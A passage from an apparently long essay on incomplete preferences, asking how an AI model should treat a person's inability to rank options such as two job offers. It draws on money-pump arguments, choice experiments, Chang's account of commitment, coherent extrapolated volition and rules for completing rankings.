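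Petersen proves that this effect has limits. If a person can rank any two options within the same group but no two options from different groups, the choice between the best options of different groups always stays open. There are at least as many of these best options as there are groups.

Trade-offs between values don't usually produce groups of this kind. In the jobs example, the person can rank a job at (5, 3) below both A and B, which would put all three in the same group, but they can't rank A against B. A weaker result does apply. If preferences are transitive, the choice stays open between options the person can't rank against each other, as long as no option of any kind is better than any of them. This result covers few real job offers, because almost any job could pay more.

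### A trading policy and a person's values

Even if Gustafsson is right that the person should close the gap, the money pump doesn't determine how. With an income weight of 0.45, the person would swap A for B and then keep B, while with 0.55 they would keep A throughout. Either weight prevents the loss. A weight of 0.9 would too, but it would rank a job at (5, 3) above B, which contradicts a preference the person already has. An assistant that settles on 0.55 can say that this ranking is safe from money pumps, but that isn't evidence that the person prefers A.

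Using Wentworth and Lorell's random draw, two assistants could produce different rankings for two people with identical preferences. Each ranking might be part of a good trading policy, but we would learn nothing from it about the person it was made for.

An assistant can avoid the losses without any new ranking. It can keep the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, plan ahead where it knows which offers are coming, and keep a list of the options the person has turned down. That list should be separate from the record of the person's preferences. Otherwise the assistant may record a preference for B because the person refused the job at (9, 3), when the refusal came only from the rule. The list should also expire, because a job the person turned down five years ago is a poor reason to exclude every slightly worse job today.

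People also change their minds, whereas Petersen's theorems under uncertainty assume that preferences stay the same. Suppose someone gives up A for B and then discovers that money matters more to them than they thought. If they now prefer A− to B, the assistant should let them take A−, although it can first check whether A is still available. This respects the freedom to change direction that Chang defends.

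Not every missed gain is a mistake. Raz gives the example of people who refuse to trade time with their spouse for money. Such a person might turn down two swaps that together would leave them with the same time and more money, because the first involves selling some of that time. Under a utility function defined only over time and money, this refusal is a loss. But the person might see refusing as part of being married, and an assistant should ask about that before committing them to a policy that accepts both swaps.

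## Whether reflection would close the gap

An assistant can protect someone from bad trades without ranking jobs A and B. There would still be a case for ranking them if the person would do so with better information or more thought, because the gap in their preferences would then be a shortcoming that idealization removes. Idealization ranges from correcting one fact to imagining years of reflection, and each degree can close some gaps and not others.

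### What each correction can close

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, gives a simple case of correcting a factual mistake. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Facts can close a gap in the same way, as when the person in the jobs example learns about job B's long commute. But facts can also open gaps, so someone who knows more may have more of them. Suppose the person prefers a job at (10.5, 3) to B, then discovers that its pay deserves only a 9. The job now scores 5.4 to B's 5.8 at an income weight of 0.4, and 6.6 to B's 5.2 at 0.6, so the person can no longer rank the two.

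Correcting reasoning errors closes a gap when the person has overlooked something their own preferences imply. A coin toss between A and B has a higher expected total than the compromise job C at every weight the person accepts. If they say they can't rank the toss against C, going through the arithmetic should settle it. The same arithmetic leaves A and B unranked, because A has the higher total at some acceptable weights and B at others.

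Experience is harder to classify because it can change people as well as inform them. Suppose the person spends a year in job B, comes to love the free evenings, and now accepts only income weights from 0.4 to 0.45. B then beats A throughout the range. A year in job A might instead have got them used to the money and left them with weights from 0.55 to 0.6, where A wins. Both years would close the gap, but in opposite directions. If the person would change in this way, an assistant that imagines only the year in job B will wrongly conclude that experience favours B.

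Yudkowsky's full idealization is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The wish to be a better person can settle a choice, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. This wish can also make many choices uncertain at once, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may have hundreds of other decisions that depend on it.

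Whether full reflection would close the gap between A and B depends on what causes it. If Dorr and colleagues are right that everyone has complete preferences, reflection might uncover the one that seemed to be missing. If "better job" is vague, longer thought won't reveal a sharper meaning, although the person could adopt one. If several rankings are permissible, two equally careful people could settle on different ones. Someone who refuses to put a price on time with their spouse may refuse more firmly after thinking about why.

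### What practice does

Experiments can test only the milder corrections. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times, without feedback. People could put off any choice, but doing so cost them 50 pence or 50 cents if that menu later determined their pay. The share of people whose choices all fitted one strict ranking rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last. The average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1. Practice alone seems to have made people more consistent.

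Repeating the choices didn't make participants more willing to choose. In the first round 16 percent put off at least one choice, and in the last round 15 percent did. Dohmen and Gerasimou relate this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which more information or deliberation might resolve, and "assertive" incompleteness, in which the person maintains that the options can't be ranked. They suggest that the steady rate of deferral is evidence of the assertive kind.

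The details weaken that suggestion. About 40 percent of all deferrals came from a single pair of lotteries, which 20 people put off all five times. Each lottery in that pair gave a half chance of playing a lottery from a second, simpler pair and otherwise paid nothing. The probabilities were multiplied out into figures such as 62.5 percent. By the independence axiom, anyone who can't rank the lotteries in one pair can't rank those in the other. Yet people put off the first pair 192 times and the simpler pair only 59 times. Many who put off the first pair were probably avoiding a tedious calculation for a smaller prize.

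The gain in consistency is also ambiguous. Of the 141 people whose choices fitted a strict ranking in both of the last two rounds, 42 followed a different ranking in each. At the end, the researchers asked people about pairs for which their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice came later. In 71 percent of these cases, people said they preferred the lottery they had chosen last. They may have learned what they preferred, or got used to choosing that lottery. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe the process as "discovering or constructing" preferences.

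### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked more directly whether people regard inconsistent choices as errors. They explained six standard rules of choice to 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates, and asked whether each rule should choose for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who had picked lottery X over Y and Y over Z would automatically get X over Z. About 85 percent of subjects accepted each rule, on average. To detect people who would agree to anything, the researchers also included reversed rules, such as one that gave subjects Z over X. About 10 percent accepted a reversed rule.

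Subjects then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. They broke the rules they had accepted about as often as the rules they hadn't. The researchers showed them each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, or leave both unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, focusing on the independence axiom and its reverse.

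| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity only | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases people did both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

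Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person changes it to fit the rule. The results for transitivity support this, since people changed their choices far more often than they gave up the rule. But people also changed their choices to fit reversed rules, which were designed to be unappealing, in a fifth of the conflicts with those rules. Online participants were as likely to do this for reversed independence as for independence. Some people will apparently change their choices to fit any rule they are shown.

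Two later studies differ on how many violations are mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the reversed rules, whose presence might make the standard ones look better. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret. About 70 percent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people see violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. But Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations than mistakes even for transitivity.

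Nielsen and Rehbeck did not test completeness. Their subjects had to pick a lottery every time and couldn't report a tie or a gap in their preferences, so the experiment can't show whether people regard such gaps as mistakes.

A gap in someone's preferences isn't an inconsistency. Suppose the person in the jobs example firmly prefers A+ to A, but takes A over B one day and B over A+ the next. If an assistant points out the cycle, they can make their choices transitive by reversing the first choice, which gives the ranking B, A+, A, or the second, which gives A+, A, B. Either change would count as a corrected mistake in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. But the person may have been right about their preferences all along. If they were picking between jobs they couldn't rank, their preferences contain no cycle to repair. An assistant that shows people their cycles should also let them answer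 that they can't rank the options. Otherwise it will prompt them to invent a ranking and then record it as a correction.

### Making a preference by committing

Chang thinks a person facing options on a par can do more than go on reflecting. *Hard Choices* distinguishes two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts about the options or from what would satisfy the person's desires. Will-based reasons are created by the person, who puts their will behind some feature of an option. Suppose someone's given reasons for a career in law and a career in philosophy are on a par. They can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives them a new reason to choose it, and they may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Someone else in the same position can commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither person has made a mistake.

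Commitment in this sense differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from the plans that protect people from money pumps because it doesn't bind a person's future choices. Someone who commits to a life with George can undo the commitment a moment later if they can no longer stand behind it, although anything they did in the meantime, such as marrying him, may have bad consequences.

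Chang's argument that the will can be a source of reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans can't explain what it is to commit. To commit is to will something to be a reason.
2. Anyone who does this presupposes that they can succeed, just as someone who stipulates the meaning of a word presupposes that they can give it that meaning.
3. It is implausible that some principle independent of the will would supply a reason whenever someone engages in an activity that presupposes they can create reasons themselves.
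4. So if commitments change our reasons, the will is the source of the new ones.

A critic could reject the first step and say that committing to free evenings just means planning for them and coming to want them more. Chang may also face a version of an objection that *Hard Choices* makes to Raz, who held that someone who can't compare a pear with a banana may still rationally choose the pear because they want it. Chang replies that if the want is relevant, the person already considered it when comparing the fruit, so Raz counts it twice. Similarly, the person choosing a career had already considered the excitement of philosophy. Chang answers that the same fact can be two reasons if it has two sources, but this will satisfy only those who already accept the will as a source.

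An assistant doesn't need philosophers to settle this, because what matters in practice is whether the preference exists before the person decides. If deciding produces the preference, either through the will or by changing what the person wants, then a model can predict it but can't find it in the person's earlier choices.

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the person will commit to free evenings, and accepts job B for them before they have thought about it. They now have the job they would have chosen, but they haven't committed to anything, so on Chang's account the reason that would have favoured B doesn't exist. Chang also thinks people partly make themselves who they are through such choices, and here the assistant has made the choice for them. It can't commit on the person's behalf, since the commitment has to come from the person's own will. Wang doubts that AI agents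 can resolve hard choices at all. Even telling the person the prediction may do some of the same harm, because it is easy to go along with whichever job a trusted adviser names.

### When someone else may choose

Many commitments are predictable, so requiring people to make them might seem pedantic. A person's sister may know that they will take job B because they have refused weekend work for years. But then there may be no gap, since on Gustafsson's account of preference, someone who would rank B higher as soon as they compared the jobs already prefers B. The case is different if the person compares the jobs carefully, finds neither better, and only then commits. The assistant can still use a forecast of that decision to get B's contract ready, while making sure that A stays available until Friday and accepting neither job.

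People also delegate choices like these. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that their subjects let rules choose for them, but also note that people generally dislike having others choose for them. Most of those rules only worked out what followed from choices the subjects had made themselves, so this is weak evidence that people would hand over an open choice between two careers. If someone does tell the assistant to pick a job, it can pick one without taking the decision away from them. It should record that the person delegated the choice, because they haven't said they prefer that job, though they may commit to it later.

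Most gaps are also too trivial for this to matter. Chang says that choices between desserts, hairstyles or toaster ovens can be hard choices, and doesn't require commitment even for careers. People can "drift" instead, as when someone goes to law school because it is the easiest path or will please their parents, without committing to either reason. Chang considers this rational, since a drifter whose given reasons are on a par doesn't act against them. An assistant that orders one of two toasters without asking has therefore usually done no harm.

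People differ, though, in which choices they consider trivial. One person accepts whatever haircut the salon offers, while another wears a Mohawk because of what it means. Asking people about every small choice would be tiresome, but an assistant can ask them once which kinds of choice they want to make themselves.

### What idealized values leave open

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should begin from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want after idealization, to the extent that they would agree. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes people who know everything the AI knows, can think as fast as it does, and know themselves perfectly. The 2004 essay also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable:

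- Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated wish has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. You wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but would complain if you didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you. At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

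Where people's future is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for their decision. When spread and muddle are high, a newly built system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. People's extrapolated selves also have more power to forbid than to command. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but not fill everyone's life with them. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky makes the rules about influence optional, partly because they might make the original design too hard to replace.

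This is much more cautious than filling every gap with a best guess, but a gap is neither spread nor muddle. Someone who can't rank A and B needn't want anything contradictory. To see how a gap differs from spread, suppose an AI simulates 100 ways in which the person in the jobs example might reflect:

- If 60 simulations end with a preference for A and 40 with a preference for B, there is spread.
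- If all 100 end with the person still unable to rank the jobs, there is no spread, although the gap could hardly be firmer.
- If all 100 end with a preference for B, there is again no spread, but we can't tell whether the person discovered that preference or committed to B every time.

The AI would have to track whether each simulation reached its result by learning a fact, correcting an error, or making a decision. Yudkowsky recognises that some answers may come only from deciding. He thinks it unlikely that a grand theory of what people should care about exists, and expects people to settle the question "the hard way, by making the decision".

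Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, but that test is too easy to pass when the friend's preferences have a gap. Someone who accepts any weight on income from 0.4 to 0.6 might agree with a good argument for B on Monday and an equally good argument for A on Tuesday. An assistant should present both arguments before it treats agreement as evidence of a preference.

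The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a research agenda that aims to derive complete preferences from partial ones. Partial preferences are the limited comparisons people make in their minds, such as that a free evening is better than an evening at work if nothing else changes. A procedure would combine a person's partial preferences into a single utility function, taking account of that person's views about how to combine them.

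Critics have asked how anyone could be confident that such a procedure captures what people care about. They also point out that if the procedure is separate from the AI and gives it a finished utility function, the AI's intelligence is no reason to trust the procedure. Armstrong answers that a capable AI could approximate the ideal procedure from a definition of it, but he accepts that this needs more research.

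Armstrong also argues that even a rough version would prevent disasters. An AI that knew only that people dislike pain might end all close relationships because they sometimes hurt. Most people have partial preferences against total loneliness, so an AI that took those preferences into account would not do this. This is a good reason to consult partial preferences, but not to merge them into one function. A set of utility functions would rule out the same disaster if every function in it ranked total loneliness low. A single function settles more choices than the set only where the functions in the set disagree, as they do about jobs A and B. There the procedure requires an exact income weight, and if the person has no view about how to choose one, whoever designed the procedure will choose it for them.

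## Closing a gap by rule, and what each rule adds

A designer who needs a complete ranking can almost always produce one. But a person's preferences usually allow many completions, so any rule for picking one adds rankings that the person never gave.

### A completion almost always exists

The Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive ranking with gaps has a completion. Zeller and Stevens (2025), in *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof of a more general version that allows ties. For a finite list of options, the idea is simple:

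1. Take a gap, such as A and B, and rank A above B.
2. Add whatever follows by transitivity. Anything at least as good as A now goes above anything that B is at least as good as.
3. This can't overturn an existing ranking. Suppose it put X above Y when Y was already at least as good as X. Then B ≽ Y, Y ≽ X and X ≽ A, so B ≽ A, and the pair was never a gap.
4. Repeat until there are no gaps.

Nothing in the first step favours A. By a corollary in *Single-crossing dominance* (2019), if a transitive ranking doesn't already make B at least as good as A, some completion ranks A strictly above B. In a gap, neither option is ranked at least as good as the other, so we can always close it in favour of either.

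The original preferences don't have to be transitive. Kotaro Suzumura proved in 1976 that preferences have a complete, transitive extension exactly when they meet the consistency condition that Bradley and Petersen use, which rules out any cycle containing a strict preference. Someone who prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but says they can't rank A+ against A−, meets this condition, and every completion will rank A+ above A−. A record that lists A+ as preferred to A, but B as exactly tied with both, breaks the condition, so it can't be completed until the assistant changes one of its entries.

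### Seven completions for four jobs

The person in the jobs example ranks A+ over A over A− and can't rank B against any of them. B can go in any of four places among the other three jobs, or tie with one of them, which makes seven completions. Each corresponds to some acceptable income weight.

| Completion, best job first | Income weight that gives it |
| --- | --- |
| B, A+, A, A− | 0.4 to 0.488 |
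| B tied with A+, then A, A− | about 0.488 |
| A+, B, A, A− | 0.488 to 0.5 |
| A+, then A tied with B, then A− | 0.5 |
| A+, A, B, A− | 0.5 to 0.513 |
| A+, A, then B tied with A− | about 0.513 |
| A+, A, A−, B | 0.513 to 0.6 |

With more jobs, some completions don't match any weight. The person can't rank the compromise job C, at (5.8, 4.8), against A or B, so a completion may put C above both. But at every weight, at least one of A and B scores higher than C. The person also prefers a coin toss between A and B to C, but under the independence axiom, anyone who ranks C above both jobs must also rank it above the toss. This completion therefore keeps all the person's stated preferences but conflicts with expected utility theory. Szpilrajn's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only a complete and transitive order.

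### Rules that pick one completion

The usual rules start from each job's lowest and highest totals across the acceptable weights. Job A's total ranges from 5.0 to 6.0, and job B's from 5.2 to 5.8.

- The worst-case rule compares the lowest totals and picks B, by 5.2 to 5.0.
- Equal weights, which here means averaging over the acceptable range, gives both jobs 5.5, so they tie.
- The best-case rule compares the highest totals and picks A, by 6.0 to 5.8.
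- A weighted mix, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, gives the best case a share α and the worst case the rest. A is then worth 5.0 + α and B is worth 5.2 + 0.6α. The mix picks B when α is below one half and A when it is above.

Each rule needs an input that the person's preferences don't contain. For the mix, someone has to set α. The equal-weights rule depends on exactly where the range ends, even though it looks neutral. If the assistant records the upper end as 0.62 instead of 0.6, the midpoint moves to 0.51 and A wins by 5.55 to 5.47.

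The worst-case rule also adds a preference for tossing a coin. A toss between A and B has an expected total of at least 5.4 at every acceptable weight, so the rule ranks the toss above both jobs, even though the person never said they would rather toss a coin than take B. The best-case rule adds the opposite preference. It ranks the toss below both jobs because the toss's expected total is never above 5.6.

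An assistant could instead pick a completion at random, but it must first choose what to draw from. If it draws a weight evenly from the range, A and B each win half the time. If it draws evenly from the seven completions, A and B each win three times in seven and tie once in seven. It must also draw only once, because separate draws for each question could produce a cycle. Wentworth and Lorell's random draw was supposed to bring an expected gain from commitment, but a draw made only to fill a gap brings no such gain.

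Hurwicz's rule also assumes that α is the same for every option. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study people who prefer one option to another only when its worst case beats the other's best case. They prove that, under two mild conditions, every completion of such preferences sets each option's value to a mix of its worst and best cases, but the mix can differ from option to option. A fixed α prevents an assistant from valuing job A at its best case of 6.0 and job A+ at its worst case of 5.08, and so recommending a pay cut.

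### Why the scale matters

Multiplying a utility function by 2 doesn't change how it ranks any job or gamble. Suppose we double the function that gives income a weight of 0.4, so that A scores 10.0 and B scores 11.6, and leave the function for 0.6 unchanged. For simplicity, suppose also that the rules use only these two functions, which are enough to record the person's preferences.

| Rule | Original totals | After doubling the function for 0.4 |
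| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | B, by 5.2 to 5.0 | A, by 6.0 to 5.2 |
| Equal weights | Tie at 5.5 | B, by 8.4 to 8.0 |
| Best case | A, by 6.0 to 5.8 | B, by 11.6 to 10.0 |
| Weighted mix | B if α is below one half, A if above | A if α is below one third, B if above |

Every verdict has changed, although the person's preferences are the same. Those preferences depend only on how A compares with B within each function, and doubling both numbers doesn't affect that. The worst-case rule also depends on which function gives A the lower total. After the doubling, the function for 0.6 always gives the lower total for these jobs, so the rule applies a weight of 0.6.

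Requiring the two weights to add up to one, as they do on the original scale, makes a job that scores 5 on both income and family time worth exactly 5 under every function. The person never said that such a job should be the fixed point for comparing different weights, so this convention doesn't make the original scale the right one.

For gambles over money, certainty equivalents solve the problem. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a utility function rates as exactly as good as the gamble. Doubling the function doubles the gamble's expected utility, but it also doubles the utility of every sure sum, so the matching sum stays the same. People with incomplete preferences may not have a single certainty equivalent, as *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) points out, but each function in their set gives one. Cerreia-Vioglio,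 Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, value a gamble p at the lowest of them:

V(p) = the lowest c(p, v) over all utility functions v in the set,

where c(p, v) is the certainty equivalent of p under v. (Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, in case there is no lowest.) In their example, someone faces an even chance of $10,000 or nothing and thinks it is worth between $3,500 and $4,500. Under this rule, they would pay at most $3,500.

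Jobs have more than one dimension, so we must convert them into a common unit, such as income with family time held fixed. This brings back some of the arbitrariness, because the result depends on the level at which we fix family time, though no longer on how we scale the utility functions. If we fix family time at 3, A is worth exactly 8 points of income at every weight and B is worth between 6.67 and 10, so the worst-case rule picks A. If we fix it at 7, B is worth exactly 4 and A is worth between 2 and 5.33, so the rule picks B.

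Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, accept that measuring everything in money is not a neutral choice. They also show how the worst-case rule can make people reluctant to trade. Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. Under this rule, they will pay at most $1 for it, because it may be worth only that, but they won't sell it for less than $2, because it may be worth that much. Similarly, if we measure each job as a change from the person's current one, someone in either A or B will stay there. An assistant that uses this rule will keep people where they are and may report their reluctance to move as a preference.

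### The case for the worst-case rule

*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known argument for completing a ranking by the worst case. In this model, as in Bewley's, a person has a range of probabilities but settled values, represented by one utility function, so the scale problem doesn't arise.

They give this person two rankings. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. The objective ranking has gaps, while the subjective ranking is complete because the person eventually has to choose. Two axioms connect them:

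- Consistency: if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is subjectively at least as good too.
- Caution: if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as an option with known odds, then the option with known odds is subjectively at least as good.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that these axioms, along with standard conditions on each ranking, make the subjective ranking follow the worst case. To see why, return to the case in which job A's income depends on a contract, so that its expected total is between 5.3 and 5.7. Compare A with a job that has a certain total:

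1. If the certain total is above 5.3, A is not at least as good at every probability, because it scores only 5.3 when the chance of winning the contract is at its lowest. Caution then makes the certain job subjectively at least as good as A.
2. If the certain total is 5.3 or less, A is at least as good at every probability. Consistency then makes A subjectively at least as good.
3. A is therefore worth exactly 5.3 in the subjective ranking, which is its worst case. B has a certain total of 5.5, so B wins.

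Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) prove a similar result for unsettled values. If a person has a set of utilities over money and always takes the sure sum when they can't rank it against a gamble, their preferences can be completed in exactly one way, which values gambles by the formula above.

How convincing this is depends on Caution. Gilboa and colleagues treat Consistency as essential to their interpretation, but call Caution much more demanding and accept that the resulting rule is extreme. Echenique and colleagues get the best-case rule by reversing Caution, so that the person takes the uncertain option when in doubt. Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) calls this kind of completion "Reckless" in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, but someone choosing between two pleasant holidays might reasonably prefer the best-case rule.

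Dropping Caution doesn't produce a neutral rule either. If the subjective ranking also satisfies the independence axiom, it has to use a single probability from the range, and the person has no grounds for choosing one. Gilboa and colleagues argue that independence is less compelling for a subjective ranking. Suppose a person knows nothing about which of two events will happen, and treats bets on them as equal. An even mix of the bets pays the same whatever happens, so the person can sensibly prefer the mix to either bet. This is a good defence of hedging against an unknown fact, but it is weaker for the coin toss between A and B, because after the toss the person still has one of two jobs they can't rank.

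A rule can also affect choices that have little to do with the original gap. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* (2017) studies people who choose between sets of options and keep their options open when in doubt. Under standard assumptions, any indecision then forces them to value flexibility in every such choice. But someone might want a contract that rules out weekend overtime because they know they would be tempted to accept it. A ranking completed by this rule can't represent that wish, even if the person's only gap concerned something else.

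### Who counts as worst off

The choice of rule can matter a great deal when governments use completed rankings to decide whom to help. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, measure well-being by equivalent income, which is the income at which a person would find an imagined life with perfect health and social relations as good as their actual life. When the person's preferences have gaps, equivalent income becomes a range. They prefer their actual life at incomes below the range, prefer the imagined life at incomes above it, and can't rank the two at incomes inside it.

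Burone and Decancq turn the range into one number using four axioms:

- People with the same range have the same well-being.
- If both ends of one person's range are at least as high as another's, that person's well-being is at least as high.
- For some fixed α between 0 and 1, a higher upper end makes up for a lower lower end when α times the first difference equals 1 − α times the second.
- If the range is a single income, well-being equals that income.

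They prove that only Hurwicz's rule satisfies all four:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end.

Suppose one person's range is €600 to €1,400 and another's equivalent income is exactly €900. The first person is worse off if α is below 0.375 and better off if it is above. The axioms don't determine α, and Burone and Decancq conclude that no neutral value exists. The rule comes mostly from the third axiom, which already assumes a straight-line trade-off with the same α for everyone. Burone and Decancq state these restrictions openly, but someone who rejects them will need an argument for another rule.

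They then surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults in February 2022. Each person chose between their actual life and an imaginary one with perfect health and social relations but half their income. The survey adjusted the imaginary income after each answer, halving the remaining range, for up to ten rounds. The questions ended early if someone answered "I don't know", as 26 percent did.

Burone and Decancq found that only 42 percent of the people in the lowest tenth under the worst-case rule (α = 0) were still there under the best-case rule (α = 1), and about 11 percent moved to the top tenth. Under the worst-case rule, 65 percent of the lowest tenth had answered "I don't know", compared with only 20 percent under the best-case rule. The average income of the lowest tenth was €1,606 a month under the worst-case rule, not far below the sample average of €1,798, and €1,075 under the best-case rule. The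 worst-case rule, though it sounds protective, thus gave priority to many people because their answers were imprecise.

Measured inequality also depended on the rule. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 100 when one person has everything, was 39.8 under the worst-case rule and 34.6 under the best-case rule.

Some of this effect comes from the questionnaire. Someone who answered "I don't know" in the first round got a range from zero to their full income, because there were no follow-up questions. The worst-case rule then put them at the bottom, even if they would certainly have preferred their actual life to perfect health on €100 a month. A few more questions on either side of the gap would have narrowed these ranges, so the 42 percent figure probably exaggerates how much depends on the rule. People who found the questions unclear were also more likely to say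 they didn't know. But people took longer over this answer than over the others, which suggests that many were thinking hard.

For about 88 percent of pairs of people, the same person was better off at every α. Burone and Decancq suggest that a government could focus on people who are among the worst off under both extremes, or agree on a narrower range of α, such as 0.25 to 0.5. They also warn that if people get priority for having wide ranges, they will have a reason to say "I don't know".

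### A check for any completion

An assistant can apply a similar test to one person's completed ranking. A result that goes back to the mathematicians Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller in 1941, and that *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) extends, says that a transitive ranking with gaps is exactly what all its completions have in common. So if a verdict holds in every completion, it comes from the person, and if some completion reverses it or makes it a tie, it comes from the rule. When the assistant has a set of utilities, it can check whether the verdict holds under every function in the set. Here is the check for some verdicts of the worst-case rule, using the original totals:

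| Verdict | Does it hold at every acceptable weight? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A+ over A | Yes | The person |
| B over a job at (5, 3) | Yes | The person |
| Coin toss between A and B over C | Yes | The person |
| B over A | No, A leads at 0.6 | The rule |
| Coin toss between A and B over B | No, B leads at 0.4 | The rule |
| A job at (9.5, 3) over B | No, B leads at 0.4 | The rule |

Trying several rules is not enough, as the job at (9.5, 3) shows. That job beats B by 5.6 to 5.2 in the worst case, 6.25 to 5.5 at equal weights, and 6.9 to 5.8 in the best case, so every Hurwicz mix of the worst and best cases picks it too. Yet B leads by 5.8 to 5.6 at a weight of 0.4, which the person accepts. The rules agree because they all ignore which weight produced each total.

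The check can also reveal the opposite error, where a rule loses a preference. A job at (8.6, 2.6) ties with A at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every higher weight, so the person prefers it under Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's formula. The worst-case rule gives both jobs 5.0 and so ranks them equal. Consistency in Gilboa and colleagues' sense allows this, because it requires only that the preferred option remain at least as good. If a completion must keep every preference, which is a stricter standard, the worst-case rule fails here, while any Hurwicz mix with α strictly between 0 and 1 passes.

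If a verdict comes from the rule, the assistant should next test it by doubling one of the utility functions or measuring the jobs at a different level of family time. If the verdict changes under either test, it depends on a unit that somebody chose for convenience, and the assistant should name that unit whenever it presents the verdict, even as cautious advice.

Some people have a rule of their own. A person might say that when they can't decide, they want the job that looks least bad from every point of view they take seriously. The worst-case verdict is then arguably theirs, but the assistant should first tell them what else the rule implies, including a preference for tossing a coin. They may want the rule for investments but not for careers. In either case, the assistant should store "B over A" with the name of the rule that produced it, so that it can delete the verdict if the person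 drops the rule or later states a preference for A.

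## Choosing while the gap stays open

A person who can't rank jobs A and B can still accept one of them by Friday. Under the basic rule, they may take any option unless they prefer another available option to it. If the offers are A, A+, B and a job at (5, 3), they may take A+ or B. They may not take A, because they prefer A+, or the job at (5, 3), because they prefer all the others.

### Best options and unbeaten options

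Amartya Sen has defended this rule in several works. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. The two coincide when a ranking has no gaps. Jobs A and B are both maximal, but neither is optimal, so someone who insists on finding the best job will never choose. A maximal option always exists on a finite list if preferences are transitive. If you start at any option and keep moving to one you prefer, you can never return to an earlier option, so you must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

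Sen's example is a man called Ashraf, who can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf might reason as far as he can and still find neither rescue at least as good as the other. Sen thinks Ashraf may then choose either rescue, but not a third outcome that is worse than both, such as the destruction of all of Iraq. The same logic applies to any two options that someone can't rank after careful thought, even if many readers will think Ashraf should save the thousand people.

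The rule also helps people who haven't finished thinking. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. One stack may well be larger, but the donkey can choose either without knowing which, because both are better than starving.

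If the donkey eats from the left stack, we learn that it prefers hay to starvation but nothing about how it ranks the stacks. Similarly, if someone who follows the basic rule takes A over B, we learn only that they don't prefer B. This means that at least one income weight they accept is 0.5 or higher. If the weights they accept run from 0.4 to 0.6, an analyst who treats the choice as a preference will conclude that all of them are 0.5 or higher and discard half the range.

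The basic rule covers one choice at a time. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley behind Strong Maximality) describes someone who adds $50 to either a safari or a diving holiday on Monday, then takes one of the two on Tuesday. The rule lets them take the holiday they didn't add the money to, so a series of choices needs an extra condition, such as Petersen's.

### A bonus in one of two boxes

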